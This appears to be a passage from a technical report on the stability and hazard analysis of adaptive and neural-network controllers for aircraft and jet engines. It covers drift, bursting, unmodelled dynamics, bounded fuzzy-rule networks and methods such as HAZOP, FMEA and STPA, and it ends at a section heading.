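The two-input network from the discussion of forgetting shows what happens otherwise. In cruise its inputs are (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. Weights of (1, 1), (3, −1) and (100, −98) all give that output. The eigenvalues of BBᵀ, which measure the information along each independent direction, are 2 and 0. If the aircraft spends half of each window in cruise and half on approach, where the inputs are (1, 0), the eigenvalues of the average BBᵀ are 1.31 and 0.19, both positive, so the data determine both weights.

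In normal operation, a controller tends to remove the variety in the data it learns from. As Jacklin explains, once the controller has found a good command, the error shrinks and so do the changes in the command. The learning algorithm may then fit its weights to sensor noise and diverge. Similar sensors, such as two accelerometers that measure the same motion on one wing, make this problem worse. Engineers can add a test signal to the command to keep the data informative, but the plant then follows its target less closely.

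When inputs are small, a very small disturbance can make a controller learn the wrong weights. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves this for a wide class of algorithms. Suppose a network has a single weight, whose correct value is 1, and its input varies with a size of 0.01. A disturbance of size 0.04 that varies in step with the input raises the measured output from 0.01 to 0.05. A weight of 5 would produce exactly these data, so an algorithm that fits its data well converges to 5. When the input later grows to 1, the network outputs 5 instead of 1.

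Reducing the disturbance does not remove the problem, because a smaller disturbance can still make the controller learn the wrong weights when the input is also smaller. The worst-case error that Tsakalis derives is the largest input times the greatest possible distance between the learned and correct weights, plus the size of the disturbance. The range of weights that the designer allows therefore matters more than the size of the disturbance.

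However, the required excitation depends on the disturbance. According to *A Historical Perspective*, Narendra and Annaswamy showed that the errors and gains stay bounded if the excitation exceeds a certain multiple of the largest disturbance. They also showed that, for some systems and disturbances, the gain drifts without limit under certain commands.

### Bursting

Drift can also produce repeated episodes of large error separated by calm, which engineers call bursting. *A Historical Perspective* explains it with an example that Anderson published in 1985. With invented numbers, let the plant's next output be 0.5y + u, and let the controller try to hold y at 1 with the command u = c₂ − c₁y. The next output is then:

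(0.5 − c₁)y + c₂

Any pair of gains with c₂ − c₁ = 0.5 can hold y at 1. With c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1, a deviation disappears in one step. With c₁ = 1.6 and c₂ = 2.1, the steady output is still 1, but each deviation changes sign and grows by 10 percent per step. A deviation of 0.01 grows past 1 within 50 steps.

While y stays at 1, the data determine only the difference between the gains. Small disturbances can move both gains together from the good pair to the bad one with almost no change in y. Then y starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies varied data, the gains move back to stable values, and y settles. The data then stop varying, so the drift can begin again.

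The bursts may occur while all signals stay bounded, and an average may hide them. Tsakalis warns that results for adaptive controllers often use the root-mean-square error, which is a poor measure of peaks. An error of 4 that lasts one second in every thousand gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.13, but for an aircraft near the ground the peak matters more.

Bursts can occur without a disturbance if the plant changes. During a quiet period, the correct weights may drift in a direction that does not affect the output for the current inputs. The measured error stays at zero, so learning does not update the network's weights. When the inputs change, the whole accumulated difference between the network's weights and the correct ones shows up in the error at once.

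### Dynamics missing from the model

Every model omits something, such as a flexible structure or the lag of an actuator. In the early 1980s engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how badly the adaptive controllers of the time could react to such omissions. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated this plant:

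2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer's model contained only the first factor, which responds with a lag of one second. In that model, no increase in the feedback gain could make the loop unstable. The second factor adds a much shorter lag of roughly 0.13 seconds. When it is included and the feedback gain is frozen at K, the loop is stable only while 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458K, so K must stay below 17.03. The simulations started at K = 0.65, well below this limit.

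The learning law removed that margin because it multiplies the error by an input and accumulates the product in a weight. If the error contains an oscillation a sin ωt and the input contains c sin ωt, the product of the two averages ac/2. With an adaptation gain of 1, the weight grows by ac/2 per second for as long as the oscillation lasts. If the two signals differ in phase by φ, the rate is (ac/2) cos φ.

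Rohrs and colleagues applied a constant command of 2.0 and disturbed the output with 0.5 sin 8t. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation while the feedback gain drifted until the loop became unstable. In another run, the disturbance was only 0.1 sin 8t, but the unmodelled part of the plant was slower and less damped. The gain drifted more slowly, but less drift was enough to destabilise the loop, which failed after about the same time.

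The loop became unstable by a different mechanism when the command included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error they are meant to cancel. When this happened, the gains were still well inside the range that was stable when they were frozen. The simulation stayed stable when the command oscillated at 8 radians per second. A designer can restrict commands to avoid dangerous frequencies but cannot restrict disturbances this way.

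Rohrs and colleagues found that, with slow drift, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. The one-gain loop follows the same rule. Halving its noise makes the drift four times slower, so the loop fails after about 400 seconds instead of 100. A quieter sensor can therefore make the fault harder to find, because a five-minute test would end before the loop failed.

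Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this slow instability as a new phenomenon, absent from feedback systems with fixed parameters. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. That judgement was fair for the unmodified laws, but later work limits its scope. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) shows that fixed limits on the learned parameters keep all signals bounded for a class of dynamics that the model leaves out, and it calculates the limits for the plant that Rohrs and colleagues used. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a similar method to obtain a robustness result for linear plants whose sensors can measure the full internal state. Both results require some knowledge of the omitted dynamics.

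### Fast learning and delay

A high adaptation gain can destabilise a loop even if the weights are close to their correct values. Consider one weight w with a constant input B. The error e between the plant and its reference model decays at a rate of 2 per second by itself, and the network subtracts a correction wB. The learning law is w' = G B e, where G is the adaptation gain. Learning then acts as an integral controller with a gain of GB², so its margins follow from the usual methods for fixed loops. For B = 1 they are:

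| Adaptation gain G | Phase margin | Delay that would make the loop unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76° | 2.7 s |
| 10 | 35° | 0.21 s |
| 100 | 11° | 0.020 s |

At G = 100, a delay of 0.02 seconds is enough to cause growing oscillations in the error and the weight. Doubling the input B has the same effect as quadrupling G, so a controller that is stable for gentle stick movements may be unstable for large ones.

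This calculation works because B is constant. In flight, B changes and the loop is nonlinear, so the usual margins do not apply directly. NASA engineers and their colleagues developed an approximation that treats the learning law as linear within a short window of time. *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control* (Nguyen and Boskovic) uses this approximation to show that a large adaptation gain can reduce the phase margin. *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis* (Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues) uses it to estimate how much delay an adaptive controller can tolerate. *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis* (Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar) describes how to change the adaptation gain during operation to preserve the margins.

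Engineers have to compromise between speed and stability when they choose the adaptation gain. Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic explain in *An Optimal Control Modification to Model-Reference Adaptive Control for Fast Adaptation* that a large gain reduces the error quickly but creates rapid oscillations that can excite dynamics missing from the model. Jacklin reports that engineers usually find a workable gain only by trial and error in detailed simulations.

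### Learning from a biased sensor

Filtering can reduce noise, but it cannot remove a constant bias. Suppose the sensor in the one-gain loop has no noise but always reads 1 too high. At k = 5, the controller drives the plant to x = −1.25, where the sensor reads −0.25. The law raises k in response to this remaining reading, and the reading does shrink as k rises. By k = 15, the sensor reads about −0.07, but the true value is still −1.07.

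An engineer who watched only the measured error would see steady improvement. After about 91 seconds, k would pass 15.08 and the loop would become unstable. With a bias of 0.1, this would take about two and a half hours.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a disturbance of the same mathematical form by setting the command to zero and adding a constant 3.0 to the measured output. The output settled at a nonzero error and stayed there for a long time, while the feedback gain grew until the loop became unstable. The constant disturbance had to be much larger than an oscillating one to cause failure in a similar time, because the loop suppresses constant disturbances better.

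The bias therefore causes two hazards. It sends the plant to the wrong place almost immediately, and it makes the loop unstable much later. Limiting the gain could prevent the instability but would leave the plant in the wrong place. Correcting that requires an independent measurement, since no change in k can reveal which part of y is bias.

### Remedies in the adaptation law

Engineers have four standard ways to make the adaptation law more robust. The table applies each to the one-gain loop with the original noise and no bias. The dead zone calculation assumes normally distributed noise.

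| Change to the law k' = 10y² | What happens to k |
|---|---|
| No change | It reaches 15.08 after about 100 seconds |
| Dead zone: no learning while y is between −0.3 and 0.3 | It reaches 15.08 after about 57 minutes |
| Leakage: subtract 0.02(k − 5) | It settles near 10 |
| Projection: stop k at 12 | It reaches 12 after about 70 seconds and stays there |
| Normalisation: divide the update by 1 + y² | It reaches 15.08 after about 104 seconds |

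The dead zone in *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019), like those in the F-15, switches learning off below a fixed threshold. This stops drift if the disturbance always stays below the threshold. In the example the threshold is three times the typical noise, but rare large readings still raise the gain. A higher threshold would slow the drift further but leave larger errors uncorrected. Tsakalis also proves that a dead zone cannot guarantee small peak errors when the plant varies.

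Leakage pulls the weights back towards a preset value. In the example, the gain k stops rising at 10, where the leakage term 0.02(k − 5) equals the 0.1 per second that the noise adds. The gain could then rise by another 50 percent before the loop became unstable. If the noise variance doubled, k would rise towards 15, where the loop rings for so long after each disturbance that the ringing could push k over the limit. At a variance of 0.025, the same balance would put k at 17.5 and the real loop would be unstable, even though a proof that ignored the delay would correctly describe the gain as bounded.

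Leakage can also undo learning that the plant needs. Suppose damage changes the plant to x' = 6x + u, so that a gain of 5 is no longer enough. Without noise, learning can hold k at 6 against the leakage only if x stays about 0.045 away from zero. This remaining error depends on the unknown change in the plant. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies this dependence as a weakness of leakage, along with poor transient behaviour. It recommends instead a combination of a dead zone, extra damping and an update rate that falls as the gain grows.

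Removing the leakage does not solve the problem either. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports simulations in which a controller without leakage regulated the plant very well, but its learned parameters grew without bound under a persistent disturbance. The F-15's error-modification term is a compromise because its leakage stops when the learning signal is zero.

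Projection keeps the weights within fixed limits, but these limits are difficult to choose. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments but that no well-defined procedure exists for setting the limit. A limit that is too low prevents the controller from learning a correction it needs, while one that is too high may become unsafe when the plant changes. In the example, k = 12 is stable with a delay of 0.1 seconds, but an extra delay of 0.025 seconds would make it unstable.

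Normalisation divides each update by a measure of the size of the signals. This addresses the problem of large inputs, since GB²/(1 + B²) can never exceed G. But it slows learning most when the signals are large, and that may be just after damage, when the pilot needs help quickly. It also does little to reduce drift caused by small signals, as the table shows.

Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the measurements instead of changing the law did not solve the basic stability problem. A filter on the plant's output left the mechanism of instability intact, and a filter on the error only moved the dangerous inputs to a lower frequency. Filters also add lag, and in the one-gain loop at k = 12.5, a further delay of just over 0.02 seconds would cause instability.

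### Training on data from inside the loop

Training a network on recorded data and then freezing it is one way to avoid drift. Lippi (2026) argues in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* that this can also fail, because the recorded data depend on the controller that was running when they were collected.

Engineers often cannot record data from an unstable machine unless a controller is keeping it stable. Suppose the machine's next state is 1.05x + u, and the existing controller always commands u = −0.6x. The data then show only that the next state is 0.45x. A network could fit them perfectly with a model in which the machine is stable by itself and commands have no effect. If a new controller relied on that model and commanded nothing, x would grow by 5 percent at every step. A command signal that varies independently of x can separate the effect of the commands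 from the machine's own behaviour, and Lippi's experiment included one.

Disturbances can bias the data as well. If a gust pushes a robot's joint forwards for several steps, the controller pushes back. The data then pair backward commands with forward motion, and the network may underestimate the commands' effect. Lippi's simulation is a weak test of this bias because its noise appears to be a new random value at each step, which the controller cannot predict.

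Even unbiased data may not cover the states that the network's commands will produce. Lippi simulated a single joint whose next position is 1.05x + 0.15x³ plus the command and noise. During data collection the target moved by only 0.3 radians in each direction. At 0.3 radians the cubic term is about 0.004, much smaller than the typical noise of 0.025. At 2 radians it would be 1.2. A network trained on the small movements therefore had almost no evidence of the cubic term, which matters in larger movements.

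Lippi proves that a frozen network with imperfect weights will shift the plant's path if the weight errors affect the commands. But the proof uses a linear approximation and a stable baseline controller, and it shows only a limited shift. Complete loss of control appeared in the simulation, where the frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

Lippi's remedy is to keep the baseline controller and let the network learn slowly online. Each update subtracts Γ times the gradient of the loss, where the loss measures performance and Γ sets the size of the step. The largest eigenvalue of Γ must satisfy:

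λmax(Γ) < 2/Lθ

Lθ is a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. With a single weight and a loss of 2θ², the gradient is 4θ and Lθ is 4, so the step size must be below 0.5. Each update multiplies the weight by −0.6 at a step size of 0.4, so the weight settles, but by −1.4 at a step size of 0.6, so it diverges.

The proof is sound, but only under demanding conditions. It assumes that the plant has settled before each update, so the formula includes neither the plant's delay nor its response time. It also requires the baseline controller to keep the plant stable at every setting of the weights, with the weights held fixed. The one-gain loop violates this condition above k = 15.08, even though its gain changes by only 0.1 per second. Slow learning therefore does not prevent the drift described earlier unless something else keeps the weights in a safe range.

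Lippi acknowledges that calculating Lθ during operation is impractical, and that checking the stability condition over the whole operating range is intractable even for the simulated joint. The simulation instead capped the size of the gradient at 0.5, which Lippi describes as a heuristic. The results were:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Baseline controller alone | 0.2037 |
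| Baseline with frozen network | 0.1218 |
| Baseline with online learning and capped gradient | 0.0044 |
| Baseline with very slow online learning | 0.7096 |
| Baseline with fast online learning and no cap | 19.3110 |

These averages cover only the 36 runs that remained stable, so they make the frozen network look better than it was and do not show how online learning performed in the other 64. The result for very slow learning is also uncertain. Its standard deviation is about 3.7, five times its mean, so a few bad runs may account for most of that mean.

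In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller had an error of 0.0062, close to the best network's 0.0044. All these results come from one simulated joint, and Lippi leaves hardware tests to future work.

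## How can the functions of a learning controller be searched for hazards?

An engineer can calculate how a loop with one gain will fail, but a real controller has too many weights and operating conditions for anyone to work through every combination. Safety engineers therefore review its functions one at a time and look for ways each could go wrong. Their methods are older than neural network controllers, but they can apply them to learning as well.

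### Functions, parts and deviations

A functional hazard analysis starts with a list of functions, written as short phrases such as "position the inlet vanes" or "limit the shaft speed". For each way a function can fail, engineers grade the severity of the worst credible effect. In civil aviation, the grades range from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The more severe the effect, the stricter the requirements and the stronger the evidence needed. Engineers can begin the analysis before anyone has chosen the hardware or written the software, because they only need to know the functions.

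Kurd and Kelly describe a closely related method called function failure analysis. Engineers look for functions that might not be provided and outputs that might be incorrect, trace the effects of these failures, and decide how to improve the design.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For example, if a memory cell sticks, one weight may stay constant, and the controller may be unable to compensate for damage in one axis. Many teams score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores, so a failure with scores of 9, 2 and 7 gets 126. The team deals with the failures with the highest products first.

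In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes one quantity at a time, states how it should behave, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to find ways it could deviate. Chemical engineers devised the method for pipes and vessels, where "reverse" means liquid flows backwards. Kurd and Kelly explain that in the software version, the guide words help a team find hazards it had not considered, along with their causes, consequences, warning signs and possible remedies.

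Ordinary software was already difficult for these methods. Pumfrey wrote in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999) that rising expectations of safety-critical computers were exposing the limits of existing analysis techniques.

### What changes when the function is learning

An ordinary control function produces a command, which the next command replaces a fraction of a second later. The function "update the weights" changes the controller itself. A wrong update stays in the weights until later data correct it, and it may do harm only under conditions other than those in which it was made. In the earlier example of forgetting, learning on approach gave the right output there but doubled the output in cruise. The analysis therefore needs to record both how each failure affects what the plant does now and how it affects what the controller will do later.

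The severity of an update also depends on the weights already in place. In the one-gain loop, raising k by 0.5 does no harm at k = 5, but at k = 15 it takes the gain past the limit of 15.08. Engineers should therefore grade an update for the worst weights the design allows, not for the weights at delivery. Likelihood scores have a similar weakness, because the chance that a weight is near its limit depends on the aircraft's history.

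An adaptation law can also cause harm when nothing fails. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes a related point about AI in general, that safety engineers must consider harm that comes from the system's intent. For a learning controller, a team can cover this by also asking what happens if the update is correct but conditions differ from the designer's assumptions.

### Guide words applied to one weight update

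The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses the loop from the discussion of fast learning, in which the weight w changes at the rate GBe. With an adaptation gain G of 1, an input B of 1, an error e of 0.8 and 80 updates a second, w should rise by 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01 in one update.

| Guide word | What happens instead | Possible cause | Effect if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
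| No | w stays the same | The dead zone is too wide, or w has reached its limit | The controller never compensates for damage |
| More | w rises by 0.1 | Someone entered the wrong adaptation gain | G is effectively 10, and the delay that makes the loop unstable falls from 2.7 to 0.21 seconds |
| Less | w rises by 0.001 | Normalisation reduces the update too much | Nearly two-thirds of the correction takes 20 seconds to build up instead of 2 |
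| Reverse | w falls by 0.01 | The estimated effect of a control surface has the wrong sign | The error doubles about every 1.7 seconds |
| Early | w rises before the plant has had time to respond | The software ignores a known actuator delay | The correction overshoots |
| Late | w rises some cycles after the error that called for it | A growing network overruns its time limit | Two cycles do little harm at G = 1 but make the loop unstable at G = 100 |
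| Other than | A different weight rises by 0.01 | The software uses the wrong index | An error in roll may change the response in yaw |

The last column assumes that the fault repeats. A single reversed update would leave w only 0.02 below its intended value, and correct updates would soon make up the difference. A study should therefore record single and repeated deviations separately.

The table also shows that a limit on the size of each update is not enough. The limit would catch "more", but in the rows for "reverse", "late" and "other than" the update has its normal size. The time available to catch a fault also depends on the adaptation gain. At G = 10, a repeatedly reversed update would double the error about every 0.3 seconds.

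Guide words are less useful for decisions about learning, such as whether the crew may switch learning on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits those decisions better.

### Why the rules must be readable

A guide word such as "more" helps only if the reviewers know what the quantity means. "More" has a clear meaning for the angle of a vane but little meaning for one of thousands of weights in an ordinary network, because each response depends on many weights, which also affect other responses. Engineers can test the network's outputs, but they can't easily say which changes to a weight would be dangerous or set a meaningful limit for it.

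York's solution was a network whose parts correspond to rules. Kurd and Kelly (2007) call it a Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN) in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, and define it as an existing type of network with added constraints from hazard analysis.

A typical rule is "if the shaft speed is low, set the vanes to 32 degrees". "Low" is a fuzzy set, a range of speeds with no sharp boundary, so a speed can belong to it to any degree between 0 and 1. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, rule i has the output:

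yᵢ = aᵢ₀ + aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

In the basic network, the final output is the average of the rule outputs, weighted by how well the inputs fit each rule. If a speed has a fit of 0.6 with a rule that outputs 32 degrees and 0.2 with a rule that outputs 10 degrees, the final output is (0.6 × 32 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 26.5 degrees.

Learning changes the edges of the fuzzy sets and the numbers aᵢ₀ to aᵢₙ. Each of these belongs to a known rule, so an engineer can extract and read the rules after learning, and can limit how much each number may change.

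### The "W" lifecycle on a jet engine

York's lifecycle for such networks is W-shaped because the work moves between readable rules at the top and the network at the bottom. Engineers insert rules into the network, extract them after learning, reinsert them with limits attached, and can extract them again while the network is in service.

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the lifecycle to a simulated Rolls-Royce Spey engine. They wanted a controller that could adapt to changes such as engine wear. Their network set the inlet guide vanes, which turn the incoming air to meet the compressor blades at a suitable angle. If the angle is wrong, the blades can stall and the engine can surge, with strong pulsations running through the airflow. A surge can cause loss of thrust or destroy the engine.

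The conventional controller sets the vane angle according to the speed of the high-pressure shaft, expressed as a percentage. The angle is 32 degrees when the speed is below 78 percent and 10 degrees when it is above 91 percent, and it decreases linearly between those speeds.

The analysis began with a HAZOP of the input and the output. For the vane angle, Kurd and Kelly applied the guide words "more", "less", "no", "reverse" and "as well as" to the value and its rate of change. "As well as" meant oscillation or an output when there should be none. Nearly every row listed the same consequences: stall, surge or overheated turbine blades. Such a table helps derive limits but does little to rank the failures. The published extract also has no row for "early" or "late".

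Next, the engineers wrote down what they knew as rules. They began with one rule for low speeds and one for very high speeds, and left the controller to learn the rules for speeds in between. The engineers then carried out an FHA, applying guide words to each rule to find failure modes. They used these failure modes to derive limits on each rule's output, on the edges of its speed range, and on how steeply the angle could change with speed.

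Other constraints deal with gaps and discontinuities. If the rule for low speeds gave 32 degrees up to 77 percent speed and the next rule began there at 17 degrees, the vanes would have to jump 15 degrees at a tiny change in speed. The constraints therefore require neighbouring rules to overlap in both speed and permitted output. Where they overlap, a connecting function replaces the weighted average and must obey the slope limits.

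The engineers then inserted the rules into the network and trained it on 91 samples of the conventional schedule. In this phase the network could add rules as well as tune them, up to four. The lifecycle calls for engineers to extract the rules between training rounds and compare them with the constraints. If they find a violation, they can correct the rule by hand or choose training data that target it. They do not yet constrain the learning itself, because the initial rules may be unsafe and the network needs freedom to move away from them.

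Learning added a rule for medium speeds and another for high speeds. A second FHA examined how each of the four rules might change in future and set these limits:

| Rule | Speed range after learning | Vane angle after learning | Permitted speed range | Permitted vane angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.9–77% | 32° | 19.9–77% | 25.3–32° |
| Medium | 60–80% | 31° | 70–83% | 17–30° |
| High | 75–92% | 29° | 80–91% | 9.87–20° |
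| Very high | 90–115.1% | 10° | 88–115.1% | 9.87–15° |

The network had just passed the check against the earlier constraints, but both new rules broke the limits on speed range and angle. The engineers had to go back to training the network. Without the second FHA, they would have certified two rules that had no limits of their own.

After deployment, the network keeps learning within these constraints. For each training sample, the program copies the current parameters, adjusts the copy, and checks it against every constraint. If the copy passes, it replaces the working parameters. Otherwise the program discards the copy and keeps the sample for later, when the learning steps are smaller. The program can also add a rule, but only if the rule meets the constraints.

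For example, suppose the rule for very high speeds gives 10 degrees, the samples give a target of 20, and each update covers a fifth of the remaining distance. The output rises to 12, 13.6 and 14.88 degrees. The next update would take it to 15.9, above the 15-degree limit, so the program rejects it. Smaller steps could bring the output closer to the limit but never past it.

### How well the bounds worked

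Kurd and Kelly tested the constrained network with four sets of 91 samples. Two sets were deliberately hazardous, and for one of these they made the learning steps so large that learning never settled. They then ran the simulated engine through a large acceleration and deceleration. The surge margin measures how far the engine is from stalling.

| Training data | High-pressure surge margin (minimum 5%) | Turbine blade temperature (maximum 1,713 °C) | High-pressure shaft speed (maximum 101%) |
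|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional schedule | 6.96% | 1,558 °C | 100.5% |
| Schedule tuned by hand for thrust | 5.19% | 1,559 °C | 100.5% |
| Hazardous data | 7.39% | 1,544 °C | 100.6% |
| Hazardous data, unstable learning | 5.17% | 1,559 °C | 100.5% |

The tuned schedule raised average thrust by about 6 percent, from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons, but used up most of the spare surge margin. The best evidence for the method is that the engine stayed within its limits even when the training data broke every safety requirement.

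The engine in these tests had no wear, although wear was a main reason for letting the network learn. The network also learned from fixed sets of samples before the engine ran, so the tests did not show what happens when the engine's response affects the next update.

The permitted angles came from an engine model with deliberate inaccuracies, and Kurd and Kelly warn that they do not represent a real engine. The permitted angles also conflict with the conventional schedule, which gives about 21.8 degrees at 84 percent speed, while the only rule that may apply at that speed allows no more than 20. In a real engine, such an error in the limits could prevent the network from learning a safe response.

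The constraints leave two further gaps. The slope limits restrict how the angle changes with speed, but not how it changes over time. At a constant 95 percent speed, one large update could move the angle from 10 to 15 degrees without breaking any published constraint. The method also assumes accurate inputs. If the true speed is 95 percent but the sensor reads 75 percent, the constraints allow up to 32 degrees, although the limit at the true speed is 15.

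Kurd and Kelly suggest logging rejected updates, because repeated rejections may mean that the training data are poor or that the engine now needs something outside its limits. In one proposed use, the network learns from the actual positions of the vanes instead of the commanded ones, so that a growing difference can reveal a failing actuator.

### Where fixed bounds fail

York engineers Kurd, Kelly and colleagues later criticised their own method in *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control* (2009). They point out that unpredictable changes in operation can invalidate the bounds, and say that engineers cannot practically derive such bounds for controllers with several inputs.

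The method needs a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets, so the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. With four sets per input, a controller with one input has 4 rules, one with three inputs has 64, and one with five has 1,024. The HAZOP of the vane angle had ten rows. If a team filled in ten rows for each rule, a controller with three inputs would need 640 rows.

The controllers also affect one another. A change in fuel flow alters shaft speed and temperatures, so the safe vane angle may depend on what the fuel controller has learned. Bounds that engineers derive for each controller separately may not be safe together.

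Even correct bounds suit only the conditions engineers had in mind. Kurd and colleagues compare normal flight with an emergency in which the pilot needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. Surge margins should be at least 6.6 percent in normal flight, but 1 percent is acceptable in the emergency because the collision is the greater danger. A network with the normal bounds might not deliver enough thrust in the emergency, while one that always used the emergency bounds would run too close to surge in normal flight.

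### Revising the bounds in operation

They answer this criticism with a framework in which software reassesses the risks during operation and adjusts the bounds accordingly. The framework has three layers. The lowest contains the adaptive controllers, such as SCANNs for the vanes, fuel flow and exhaust nozzle, which report their settings and condition. The top layer combines these reports with the aims of the flight to produce a safety policy, a ranked list of the risks to reduce and the controllers that should act. The middle layer applies the new settings and requests another plan when the assumptions behind the current one no longer hold.

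In the collision example, the policy ranks avoiding the collision above preserving the engine and permits a surge margin of just over 0.5 percent. A genetic algorithm then searches for suitable settings by generating many candidates, keeping the better ones and varying them. It sets all the controllers together, because separate searches could produce settings that conflict. To save time, it can start from a library of solutions to similar situations.

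An engine model predicts the effects of each candidate solution now and in the near future, and the software rejects those that do not reduce the risk enough. The software also has to find and apply a solution before the predicted failure, for example within 20 seconds if the model predicts that the turbine blades will fail in that time.

Kurd and colleagues concede that the framework creates its own hazards. New bounds can cause a spike in the output of a running controller. If the vanes are at 28 degrees and the new bounds permit only 15 to 20, enforcing the bounds at once drops the command by at least 8 degrees in one control cycle, which may damage hardware or disturb the airflow. The proposed remedy is a function that smooths the transition. At 10 degrees per second, however, the vanes would stay outside the new bounds for 0.8 seconds. Designers therefore have to weigh a sudden movement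 against a delay in reaching the safe range.

A wrong model could lead the software to approve a harmful plan. This is a serious weakness because the framework is meant for unexpected conditions, where engineers have the least data to check the model. Kurd and colleagues suggest that machine learning could keep the model up to date. That would add another learning component, which would need its own hazard analysis.

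Faulty or late sensor readings can make the software misjudge the risk and take unnecessary or incorrect action. The software may also plan too slowly. For example, the turbine blades may overheat while it looks for a way to reduce an excessive shaft speed, so the plan is out of date before it takes effect. If this keeps happening, the software may observe and plan indefinitely without acting.

The framework also depends on engineers identifying hazards before flight. Its safety argument requires a list as complete as they can make it, and the software only reassesses the risk of hazards on that list. For this reason, Kurd and colleagues distinguish "unexpected" conditions from "unknown" ones. Severe overheating is unexpected in a regularly maintained engine, but an engineer can foresee it. The framework cannot help with unknown hazards, which nobody foresaw.

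The evidence for this approach is limited to a concept and an example from an engine simulation in which the software accepts or rejects candidate settings. Kurd and colleagues say that much work remains, including work on the safety of the generated policies and the accuracy of the model.

### Guidance since 2006

In 2006, safety engineers had general frameworks for assessing software risk but no guidance on the special features of neural networks, and some of the frameworks did not suit these networks. Later work provides some of this guidance, mainly for networks that engineers train before release. For example, BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies a safety framework for AI in road vehicles to an object detector.

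Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies FMEA to the process of building a network. It covers each stage of a typical machine learning pipeline, lists failure modes and countermeasures, and provides a template that a team can adapt.

With online learning, the controller runs the whole pipeline itself, from collecting data to using new weights. In the F-15, the pipeline ran 80 times a second. An engineer can still analyse these stages with FMEA, but any countermeasure that relies on a person to inspect data or approve a release needs an automatic replacement.

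Interactions between functions are harder to cover. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* warns that AI in cars makes previously separate systems depend on one another, which creates risks that conventional methods often handle poorly. York's engineers had the same problem with their fuel, vane and nozzle controllers.

Experts disagree about whether FMEA suits AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it among the basic tools of safety-critical design, but Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems because they come from hardware safety. Her objection is strongest for an ordinary network, where a dangerous response may come from thousands of weights with no single faulty part. It is weaker for the adaptation law, a short calculation whose inputs, sign, size and timing can each fail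 in ways that engineers can list. York's readable rules let engineers analyze what the network has learned in a similar way, but only for controllers with few inputs.

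## How can the process that changes the controller be analysed?

A guide-word study can trace what one wrong weight update would do. But people and software also decide when learning starts, when it stops, and when a fixed controller takes over again. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats each of these decisions as a command that may be unsafe in some circumstances. Nancy Leveson developed the method, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

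### The four steps of STPA

Engineers begin with the losses that the people concerned can't accept, such as a death or the destruction of an aircraft. They then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst environment. For example, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground is a hazard. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

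Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers command which processes, with commands running downwards and feedback upwards. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, has a control algorithm, which selects commands, and a process model, which is its information about the state and behaviour of the process it controls.

Engineers then examine each command for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds and illustrate them with an automatic brake.

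| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not brake after landing, although the crew armed it |
| Provided | The controller brakes during a normal take-off |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

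"Provided" also covers commands that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction. The context has to state the true conditions, here a normal take-off. If an engineer writes "brakes when it wrongly registers a landing", the entry already contains a cause, and the team may overlook other causes.

Engineers look for causes in the last step, when they write loss scenarios. They ask why a controller would issue an unsafe command, and why the plant might not carry out a safe one. For example, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. If the controller registers that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because new analysts get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

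### Accidents in which no component failed

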